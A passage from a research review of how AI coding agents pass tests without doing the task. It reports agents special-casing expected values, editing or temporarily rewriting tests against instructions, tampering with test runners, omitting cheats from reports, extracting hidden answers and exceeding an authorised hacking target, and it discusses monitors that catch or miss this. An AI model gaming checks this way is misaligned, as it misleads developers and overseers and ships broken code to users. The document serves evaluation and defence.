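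Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between two patches is not necessarily a mistake. An issue may leave a case unspecified, as the shop's price list did for large orders to islands, and two patches that handle that case differently can both do what the issue asks. The two models also compared the patches by reading them, without running the code, so some of the differences they reported may not exist.

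Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, required a failing test as evidence of each mistake. Their system audits a passing attempt in four steps:

1. An agent splits the task description into separate requirements, reads the patch and looks for requirements that it may violate.
2. The agent writes a test for each suspected violation.
3. It runs the test on the benchmark's reference solution, which must pass, and on the patch, which must fail.
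4. A second agent checks whether the task description really requires what the test checks.

The reference solution guards against tests with wrong expected results. The last step is meant to exclude tests that only check whether a patch makes the same choices as the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, mostly by models from 2026. They refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4 percent:

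| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

The overall figure mainly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the refuted attempts, and the SWE-Marathon figure covers only two tasks. The range across benchmarks is more informative. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small bug fixes with clear descriptions, and few passing attempts there turned out to be wrong. DeepSWE has longer tasks, for which engineers wrote new tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. Longer tasks usually have more requirements, so there are more for the tests to miss.

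One DeepSWE task required a programming language to support assigning values to a list in reverse order. One attempt copied the values one at a time, which worked as long as they came from a different list. When a program used this feature to reverse the list 1, 2, 3 in place, the code overwrote the 3 before reading it and produced 1, 2, 1. The benchmark's tests only used a separate list, so they did not expose the bug.

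METR's maintainers rejected a far larger share of passing patches than the 7.6 percent for SWE-bench Verified. The two studies used different models, and METR covered only three of the projects. Much of the difference probably arises because Yao and colleagues counted only demonstrable violations of the task description, while maintainers could also reject badly written code. A team that cares only about behaviour on small, clearly described bugs could find the lower figure somewhat encouraging.

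The audit may miss violations, because the agent stops after at most three rounds of writing tests. It may also report violations that are really matters of interpretation. Yao and colleagues tried a version that audits only a few attempts at each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, this version refuted 1,863 attempts, while the full audit refuted 1,265 and agreed with only about half of the 1,863. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. The number of false passes therefore depends partly on how strictly someone reads the task description.

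The experiment also gives some evidence on whether better tests could have replaced reading the code. Yao and colleagues had an agent write additional tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution, without seeing any attempts. These tests exposed only 13 percent of the attempts that the full audit refuted. After the agent had also audited up to three attempts per task, its tests exposed 72 percent. Much of the improvement presumably came from reading the attempts, because someone who has seen code copy values one at a time knows to test whether it can reverse a list in place. The agent was a language model, so the result supports reading the code, but not necessarily having a person read it.

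Damage elsewhere is harder to find this way, because a task description seldom lists everything that must stay the same. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for the web browser qutebrowser that passed the tests. The patch added a list function that older versions of the browser lacked, but the function then appeared as an extra item when a web page looped through a list in one common way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that wrote the patch, had identified the problem but left it because "tests won't check".

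### Security repairs

Teams that repair security holes often have an input that crashes the program, so they can test a repair by checking whether that input still causes a crash. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this check is. They gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C or C++ projects. Each agent received the program, the crashing input and a report of where the crash happened.

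Shen and colleagues then applied two stricter checks. For the security check, they used fuzzing to generate other inputs that triggered the same vulnerability, and the patched program had to handle all of them without a memory error. For the behaviour check, they ran harmless inputs through the patched program and a version they had repaired by hand. The outputs had to match, and the patched program also had to pass the project's unit tests.

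On average, 83.1 percent of the patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 percent passed all the checks. For the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2 and 59.2 percent. The agents' scores for stopping the crash were also a poor guide to their ranking on the full set of checks. GPT-5, running in the open-source agent OpenHands, ranked fourth for stopping the crash but eighth on the full set. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task led to only a few more solved tasks.

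The most common failure was a local repair that stopped the reported crash but left its cause in place. In an example from an older benchmark, the mruby language's compiler was supposed to pack a function's arguments into a list once there were 15. Because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left them unpacked, and another part of the program crashed when it tried to read an ordinary value as a list. The developers corrected the condition, whereas the agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was a list. Similar code elsewhere still crashed. If the first argument was itself a list, the program silently treated it as the complete set of arguments and produced a wrong result.

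Other agents stopped a crash by deleting the code responsible. In nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, one agent removed the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. The program no longer crashed on the original input, but it also no longer extracted that information.

On average, about a fifth of these patches failed the project's unit tests, so a team's own tests would have caught them. Without the comparison of outputs, the share of tasks solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher, so about 15 percent of the patches that passed the other checks changed the program's behaviour on harmless inputs. Shen and colleagues examined the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. Among the Codex patches they examined that had passed every check, 7.1 percent fixed only part of the cause.

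These results probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary security work. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose correct repair lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so patching the crash site was usually wrong. But a team repairing a new vulnerability has no correct version to compare its patch with. It could compare the patched program's outputs with the old program's, but would then have to decide which differences the repair was supposed to cause.

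### Correct patches that tests reject

Tests can also fail a correct patch. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that SWE-bench had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That suggests a low rate of false rejection, but the sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of 27 issues, a true rate of 16 percent would produce at most one such issue about one time in twenty.

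OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 found tests that reject correct solutions. Brand and Denain had found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2025. They examined 40 issues that none of the five leading agents had solved and, using a deliberately strict standard, judged 14 of them invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too narrow. One description mentioned a fault with negative hours, but the tests also required a fix for negative minutes. They estimated that 5 to 10 percent of all issues in SWE-bench Verified were invalid.

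Unsolved issues are likely to include many with bad tests, because a test that rejects correct patches helps keep an issue unsolved. For the same reason, false rejections make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 20 percent of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified. If 5 to 10 percent of the issues are invalid and the model failed all of them, they account for a quarter to half of its failures.

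False rejections make agents look worse than they are on a benchmark, and may partly offset the false passes in the total score. In a team's own work, the two errors do not offset each other. If a test still checks for the shop's old free-delivery threshold, an agent told to make every test pass may restore that threshold, and the CI service will approve the change.

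## Experiments in which the tests become the agent's target

Most of the agents in the last section could not run the tests that graded them. In everyday work agents usually can, and they may try to pass the tests instead of fulfilling the request. Two experiments from 2026 examined how this affects the finished program. Both used correct tests that nobody altered, so tampering cannot explain the results.

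### One component, with and without test feedback

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had agents rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around with the arrow keys. The original uses the web framework React, and the agents had to rebuild it in another, Angular. They had to deliver a library, a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own pages, and the task description ruled out "monolithic demos". The original code served as the specification, so an agent could look up any behaviour it was unsure about.

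The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser. A library has nothing to click on until a page uses it, so the tests need demonstration pages. GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times with each of two models under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- **No tests.** The agent had to check its work against the original and stop when it thought it had finished. The researchers ran the 222 tests afterwards.
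- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests whenever it liked. It saw their names and results but not their code. Its instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The agent had the same access, but its instructions told it to run the tests, fix whatever failed and run them again. It could finish once they passed and it had covered what the task required.

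| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run | Runs with unused or missing library parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
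| Tests without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own unit tests, which did not cover the clicking and dragging that the browser tests check. One agent considered a browser test and decided it wasn't necessary.

With the tests available, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other, a GPT run that scored 161, the agent never ran the tests and finished in about nine minutes. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had put at least one of four functions (sorting, selection, resizing and arrow-key navigation) in the demonstration pages instead of having them use the library. Counting each function in each run separately, the library also contained a working version that nothing used in 12 cases, and no working version in eight. In one GPT run, the agent delivered a single 1,758-line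 file and no library, although its closing message listed standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing.

The web shop could run into the same problem. Suppose it asks for a function to calculate delivery fees that its website, phone app and warehouse can all call, but its tests check only the fee shown on the website. An agent that writes the calculation into the web page will pass the tests, but the app will have no function to call. If the agent also leaves an unused function in the library, the app's programmers may rely on code that no test has run.

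### Switching off the library

To confirm that the unused code was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it. They replaced the library's method for changing a column's width with one that did nothing, then ran the 29 resizing tests again. In one of the Claude runs where the pages used the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed. In a GPT run where the pages didn't use it, all 29 still passed. The researchers repeated this for all 12 unused parts, and the test results never changed. For comparison, they also disabled three parts that the pages did use, and tests began to fail in all three cases.

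The check is in effect mutation testing with one very large mutant. Ordinary coverage would probably have revealed the unused parts too, but not the missing ones. A person who opened the demonstration pages and looked for the library would have quickly noticed both problems. A short script that counts how often the pages refer to the library also detected both, and its results matched the researchers' own judgments in all 48 cases. An automated check can therefore replace this piece of reading, but someone first has to think to ask whether anything uses the library.

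### How much of this the tests caused

The comparison between conditions is weaker than the table suggests. The agents without tests delivered no demonstration pages that the browser tests could use, so the researchers wrote pages that called the agents' libraries. In those six runs, the researchers therefore could not have found a second copy of the behaviour in an agent's own pages. They could still find missing library parts. One of the six Claude and GPT libraries had no arrow-key navigation, which the researchers' page supplied, and this looks like a missing part by the standard applied to the other runs. The researchers' pages also affected the scores. One GPT run's score fell from 170 to 148 after the researchers found that their page was doing some of the library's work.

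The agents' plans and files provide evidence, independent of these pages, that the tests changed the agents' aim. One GPT agent with access to the tests planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", while one without access planned reusable pieces. All three Claude runs without access to the tests included 10 or 11 test files written by the agent, along with the file needed to publish the library. None of the six Claude runs with access included the agent's own tests or the publishing file, even when the pages used the library throughout. The GPT agents also stopped writing their own tests when they had access. Later maintainers of these libraries will have less protection against regressions unless they also receive the browser tests and demonstration pages.

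The warning may have helped, since parts were unused or missing in two of the six runs with it and five of the six without it. But a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, and the researchers had also changed several other instructions. The experiment shows that code can get a near-perfect score even when the thing requested is missing. With only one task and two models, it can't show how often that happens, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that it does.

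### Features that work alone and fail together

The Microsoft agents could run the same tests that graded them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used separate tests for the two purposes. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, with a reference solution of 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of 110,000 lines. Each agent received a specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the features, and the specification warns that users will do so. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference:

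gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One task was to build a database. To list a shop's customers who had spent more than 100, the database would have to join the customers to their orders, group the orders by customer, add up each group and filter the totals. The visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately. In one agent's database each of these worked, but the grouping code did not recognise columns that came from a join. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones.

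The agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. According to the abstract, the gap between the two grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points, measured at the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. At that rate, doubling the size of a program adds about 8 points. Size explains about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so a team could not predict its own gap from the length of its program.

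Size may not be the cause either. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, which is about one test for every 100 lines of the reference solution in the short tasks and one for every 840 lines in the long ones. The long tasks are also all in C or Go, while most of the short ones are in Python. Each step of an agent's work was limited to ten minutes, or 20 for compilers, which presumably hurt the largest programs most. The result still matters to a team whose code grows faster than its tests, but it may have more to do with sparse testing than with length.

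Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and a crude measure of programming ability. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests but differed on the held-out tests. A team that switches to a cheaper model might therefore see no change in its test results while the program gets worse.

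Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out test scores. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. This is partly because the search keeps whichever version does best on the visible tests. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search later discarded it for a program that had memorised the expected answers, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

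An earlier study of code optimisation, which Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, found a similar pattern. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the researchers then checked whether a whole training program ran faster. The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at the 10th step and by 57.8 at the 100th.

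### Gaming or failed integration

Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, a term for raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They reason that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. That seems right, but a gap doesn't show that the agent gamed the tests. The agent may have tried to make the features work together and failed. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately hacking in the case of the database, and they found few deliberate exploits when they sorted the failures by hand.

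Some gap would appear even if the agent had never seen a test. If each feature works correctly 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 97 percent of the time and a test that needs four features passes about 89 percent of the time (0.97^4). That is a gap of 8 or 9 points. This effect can't explain gaps of 40 or 50 points, but it means that the expected gap without gaming is above zero.

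A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision provides a real example. Its developers had used a different test suite and never SpecBench's. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points that cannot have come from aiming at the visible tests. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite behind its development contained only valid programs. (These failures also show that the held-out tests do more than combine features from the visible ones.)

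Zhao and colleagues tested the cause more directly by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had the ability to build these combinations and lacked only the information, the gap should shrink. For the SQL database it fell from 35 points to 9, a difference of about three tests, since the task has only 11 held-out tests. For the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are hard to build, which is evidence against calling the whole gap reward hacking.

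SpecBench also lacks a comparison group of agents that worked without visible tests, so it cannot show how seeing the tests affects agents' results. Other studies suggest that seeing tests usually helps. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to build whole projects from a written description. They scored much higher when they could see all the tests that would grade them, but still no higher than 60 percent. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests, and leaving the tests from earlier requests in the project raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. Some of those tests also counted towards the grade, so part of the gain may be limited to those tests.

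In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, long engineering tasks with some example cases to work on. The finished work still scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on hidden ones. The gap averaged about 11 points where the hidden cases resembled the provided ones, and 24 where they differed by design. On five of the nine tasks with similar cases, the gap was at most about 3 points. The researchers found attempts to exploit the scoring in only 1.3 percent of runs, so most of the gap probably came from agents preparing for the cases they had and overlooking the others. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

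The cause of the failure matters little to a team deciding whether to accept a program, because the database fails on the shop's query either way. But it does matter for the remedy, because removing an incentive to cheat won't help an agent that can't make the parts fit together.

### What held-out tests, audits and instructions changed

Held-out tests reveal faults that visible tests miss and that the agent otherwise has no reason to look for. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that between 5.6 and 18.8 percent of programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. In one setting, the model's first attempts passed every visible test in all 55 cases. The model therefore revised none of them, and allowing more rounds of revision would not have fixed the five that failed the hidden tests.

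Telling an agent about held-out tests may also change how it works. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) had two agents write a program that identifies recited Quran verses from an error-prone transcript. At first the agents could see every recording used for scoring, and Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program in each of three runs, while Claude Code wrote in none. The researchers then held back 107 of the 258 recordings, told both agents so, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the others. Codex stopped hardcoding answers. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show how much the held-out recordings contributed, and removing the expected answers from the reports also makes memorising much harder.

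Codex still had the larger gap in every run of this second round, but it made fewer errors than Claude Code on the main part of the task in the held-out recordings. The gap is therefore a poor basis for choosing between programs. A compiler that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero, as Zhao and colleagues found with some of theirs. A team should compare the held-out results and use the gap to judge how far to trust the visible ones.

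*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes how a team might do this routinely, although for AI agents built from prompts rather than for ordinary programs. The method holds back 30 to 60 percent of the tests, including boundary cases and rephrased versions of the visible ones. In production, any held-out test that fails joins the visible set, and the system rebuilds the agent. The failure then helps improve the agent, but the test is no longer hidden, so the team has to keep supplying new ones.

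Held-out tests would not have solved the problem in the Microsoft experiment, because the pages behaved correctly and more browser tests of them would mostly have passed too. Finding the unused library took an audit of the code's structure. The shop could get a similar result by writing a small program that calls the delivery function directly, as the phone app would, and running the tests on that.

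Instructions have had less effect. Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on finished work in two tasks. They told some of the agents to check every change against the same provided cases as before and to keep the original unless a change did better. These agents left their work unchanged in 18 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent for the rest, but the hidden scores were practically the same.

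Asking agents to look for gaming in their own work produced mixed results in the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues. When the model reviewed its history after each apparent improvement, the share of graphics tasks with only an apparent gain fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the share rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent with the same instruction.

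## Experiments on agents that special-case or alter tests

The agents in the last section could have passed their tests by meeting the specification. Sometimes an agent can't, because the task is too hard for it or a test is wrong. Suppose somebody at the web shop misreads the price list and changes the test for a 2 kg parcel in an order worth 20, so that it expects a fee of 9 instead of the correct 5. The correct function now fails that test. An agent told to make every test pass could stop and report the contradiction, or it could make the test pass in one of three other ways.

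It could special-case the program:

```
def delivery_fee(weight, order):
    if weight == 2 and order == 20:
        return 9
    if order >= 50:
        return 0
    if weight <= 2:
        return 5
    return 9
```

An agent could alter the test by weakening the assertion from `== 9` to `> 0`, which almost any program would pass, or by marking the test to be skipped. It could also leave the code and the test alone and interfere with the program that runs the tests, for example by changing the settings that control which tests run.

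The special case immediately overcharges customers: one with a 2 kg parcel and an order worth 20 pays 4 too much. Altering the test or the test runner doesn't change what this customer pays, but it removes a warning, so the tests may miss the next mistake in the fee for 2 kg parcels.

### ImpossibleBench

Measuring how often agents special-case or alter tests normally requires someone to judge whether each pass is legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by giving agents tests that contradict the task description. A program that follows the description cannot pass these tests, so any pass is illegitimate. The paper defines an agent's cheating rate as the share of these tasks it passes.

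Zhong and colleagues used 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and had a model make two impossible versions of each. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. The conflicting version adds a copy of an existing test with a different expected result, so no program can pass both without cheating. For the SWE-bench issues, they discarded any altered test that the original human patch, or an empty patch, could pass. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to modify them, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

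GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. Agents cheated far less on the puzzles, which involve a single function, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off versions. Agents cheated more often on the issues whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand the code before it can find a way to cheat.

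Some of these passes may have been misunderstandings. One task asked for Django, a web framework, to use the current names of two database settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task. In an ordinary project, a test is often more precise than the description, so following the test can be reasonable. This defence is weaker for the conflicting version, because no reading of the task satisfies both assertions.

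These rates measure how often agents cheat when a test is wrong, not how often they cheat in ordinary work, where most tests are right. Even SWE-bench Verified contains some wrong tests.

The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of the tasks they passed, although their instructions forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 edited tests and special-cased, but they also used two other methods that leave the test files unchanged. They wrote values that count as equal to whatever a test compares them with, and functions that return a different answer the second time a test calls them.

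### What newer models do

Developers have known about the problem since at least May 2025, when Anthropic described it in a system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks). According to the card, as quoted in a forum post by Taucher (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hard-code the expected values or write overly narrow code to pass tests.

Later models still do this, but less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent when the prompt discouraged it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 45 and 37.5 percent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested several developers' models on coding and other tasks. All the leading models exploited gaps in their instructions, Grok 4 most often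 and the Claude models least.

The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which used the ImpossibleBench puzzles. Ghosh committed to the hypotheses and analyses before each paid experiment. The agents could edit the test file, and Ghosh reran the tests on a copy of each agent's finished work.

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
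| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

Half the tasks for each model were conflicting versions, and no model passed any of those. Sonnet therefore passed 43 percent of the one-off tasks, far more than GPT-5's 2.9 percent in 2025. The comparison is unfair because GPT-5 had no tools for running commands or editing files, and Zhong and colleagues found that such tools raised the cheating rate for most models. Still, the result counts against assuming that the problem disappears with newer models. Cheating also did not simply rise or fall with ability, since the strongest and weakest of the three models both cheated rarely.

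Every illegitimate pass came from special-casing, and none had an edited test in the finished files. In three runs, however, Sonnet changed the impossible assertion so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next step. Ghosh found this only in the log of the agent's actions.

In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any tests. Reading the test file was apparently enough to prompt the special-casing, without repeated failures.

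Adding one sentence to the instructions made a large difference. Sonnet passed 22 of 60 one-off tasks without it, and fewer with each of four sentences:

| Content of the added sentence | Tasks passed, of 60 |
|---|---|
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

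Sonnet did about as well as before on 30 unaltered tasks, but a sample that small could reveal only a large loss. The plain rule worked best although it mentions no observer, so the threat of detection can't be the whole explanation. Ghosh tested only one wording of each sentence, and tested only the first sentence on another model, Haiku. Haiku passed two of the 60 tasks without that sentence and one with it.

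Ghosh also checked whether the agents disclosed the special case in 55 cases, made up of the 46 in the first table and nine from runs with the warning about an AI reviewer. When Ghosh asked for a final report that included "anything they should know", the agent named the special case in all 55. Without that request, Sonnet mentioned it in none of its 47 cases, Opus in none of its five, and Haiku in two of its three. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no messages while they worked, so their silence may reflect terseness more than concealment. A developer who saw only the passing tests would not have known about the special case.

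The study has a single author and covers one company's models on single-function puzzles. The short tasks probably explain why special-casing was the only method that appeared, since Zhong and colleagues saw much more test editing in larger projects.

### Why training can reward it

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they fail, an attempt that passes by special-casing or altering the tests gets the same score as one that solves the task.

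A simple calculation shows when cheating pays. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes and g the chance that a cheating attempt does. Suppose a monitor catches a share m of the cheating attempts and gives them a score of 0. On average, cheating earns more if

g × (1 − m) > h

For a hard task with h = 0.2 and g = 0.9, the monitor has to catch at least 78 percent of the cheating to remove its advantage. If the tests are wrong and an honest attempt cannot pass, h is 0, and cheating has a higher expected score than honest work unless the monitor catches all of it. The developer would then have to score detected cheating below zero, or give some credit for reporting that the task is impossible.

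Training data contain such tasks. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes one whose instructions asked only for code to delete a dataset, while its test required a message with a spelling mistake in it. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, had an automated reviewer go through one model's attempts at its training tasks and look for seven suspicious behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those attempts that passed |
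|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test runner or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Fetching a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

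Special-casing falls in the top row, and the two kinds of tampering were much rarer. Sixty percent of all attempts passed, but those that involved tampering passed less often. The Qwen Team attributes the lower rate to its efforts to close known loopholes, but agents may also tamper mainly when they are already failing. Attempts that fetched a finished solution had the highest pass rate, so training on these scores would encourage fetching most.

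The labels cover some innocent behaviour. In one attempt labelled as changing tests, the agent had only added a file that reproduced the bug. In another, labelled as interfering with the test runner, the agent planned to skip a test on library versions that lacked the relevant feature, which is often legitimate.

The Qwen Team then trained a model with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, chiefly looking up solutions. On three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor passed an average of 68.8 percent of the issues, but 28.6 points of that came from attempts that the monitor would have flagged. The model trained with the monitor passed 61.1 percent, almost entirely through attempts that the monitor did not flag. Anyone comparing only the pass rates would have chosen the wrong model. Because the same monitor supplied the penalties and measured the result,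 the model trained with it may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit gaps in their instructions substantially more often, which supports the link to training.

### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task rules out. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent program. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

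METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 40. Scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

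None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success rewards the cheating. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

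METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, and would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, raises a somewhat similar concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that when a hacking task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none. The same announcement acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The hacking result also concerns which computers a model has permission to attack, so it is at best indirect evidence about how Astra would treat the shop's delivery test.

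### Remedies and what they cost

Making the tests read-only stops agents from gaining anything by editing them. Zhong and colleagues did this by restoring the original test files before scoring, and the agents did about as well on the real issues as before. A CI service can do the same by taking the tests from the main branch rather than from the agent's copy. Read-only tests would have blocked most of the Claude models' illegitimate passes on large projects in 2025, but none of those in Ghosh's study, because special-casing changes only the program.

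Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the real issues. Part of the reduction also comes from the experiment's design, since an agent can hardly guess a wrong expected result that it never sees. In ordinary work, held-out tests are good at exposing a program that handles only the visible cases, like the table of three answers, but much worse at exposing a single special case in an otherwise correct program. The function above overcharges only for a 2 kg parcel in an order worth exactly 20, and a random sample of 3,000 orders could easily include no such order.

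A team can also have someone other than the agent write the tests. Neither Ghosh nor Zhong and colleagues varied who wrote them, so the argument for this rests mostly on the earlier evidence about where expected results come from. A separate author protects against an agent that misreads the price list and writes its tests to match. It doesn't prevent special-casing, and a separate author could just as easily have written the shop's wrong test.

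Letting agents report failure addresses their reason for cheating, and may bring the most benefit for the effort of these measures. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase they could submit to end the task and ask for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, with only a small loss in performance on the real issues, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The wording of the task also mattered. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in up to 92 percent of cases under looser instructions, but in 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 percent to 33. A team whose standard prompt says "make all the tests pass" could therefore gain a lot by changing it, although someone would then have to read the reports, which takes time the team may have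 hoped to save.

Asking the agent for a report at the end takes even less work, and it revealed all 55 special cases in Ghosh's study. But a team would have to trust that the report is honest, and a model trained to write reports that readers like might leave more out.

Another model can look for cheating by reading the agent's work. In Ghosh's study, a model judge caught all 55 cases of cheating and wrongly flagged five of 202 honest passes. Simple rules, including one that searches the program for values copied from the tests, caught 27 of the 55. Zhong and colleagues' model judges caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the puzzles, but only 42 to 65 percent on the SWE-bench tasks, which are more like most teams' work. The changes in those tasks are larger and the agents' excuses more plausible.

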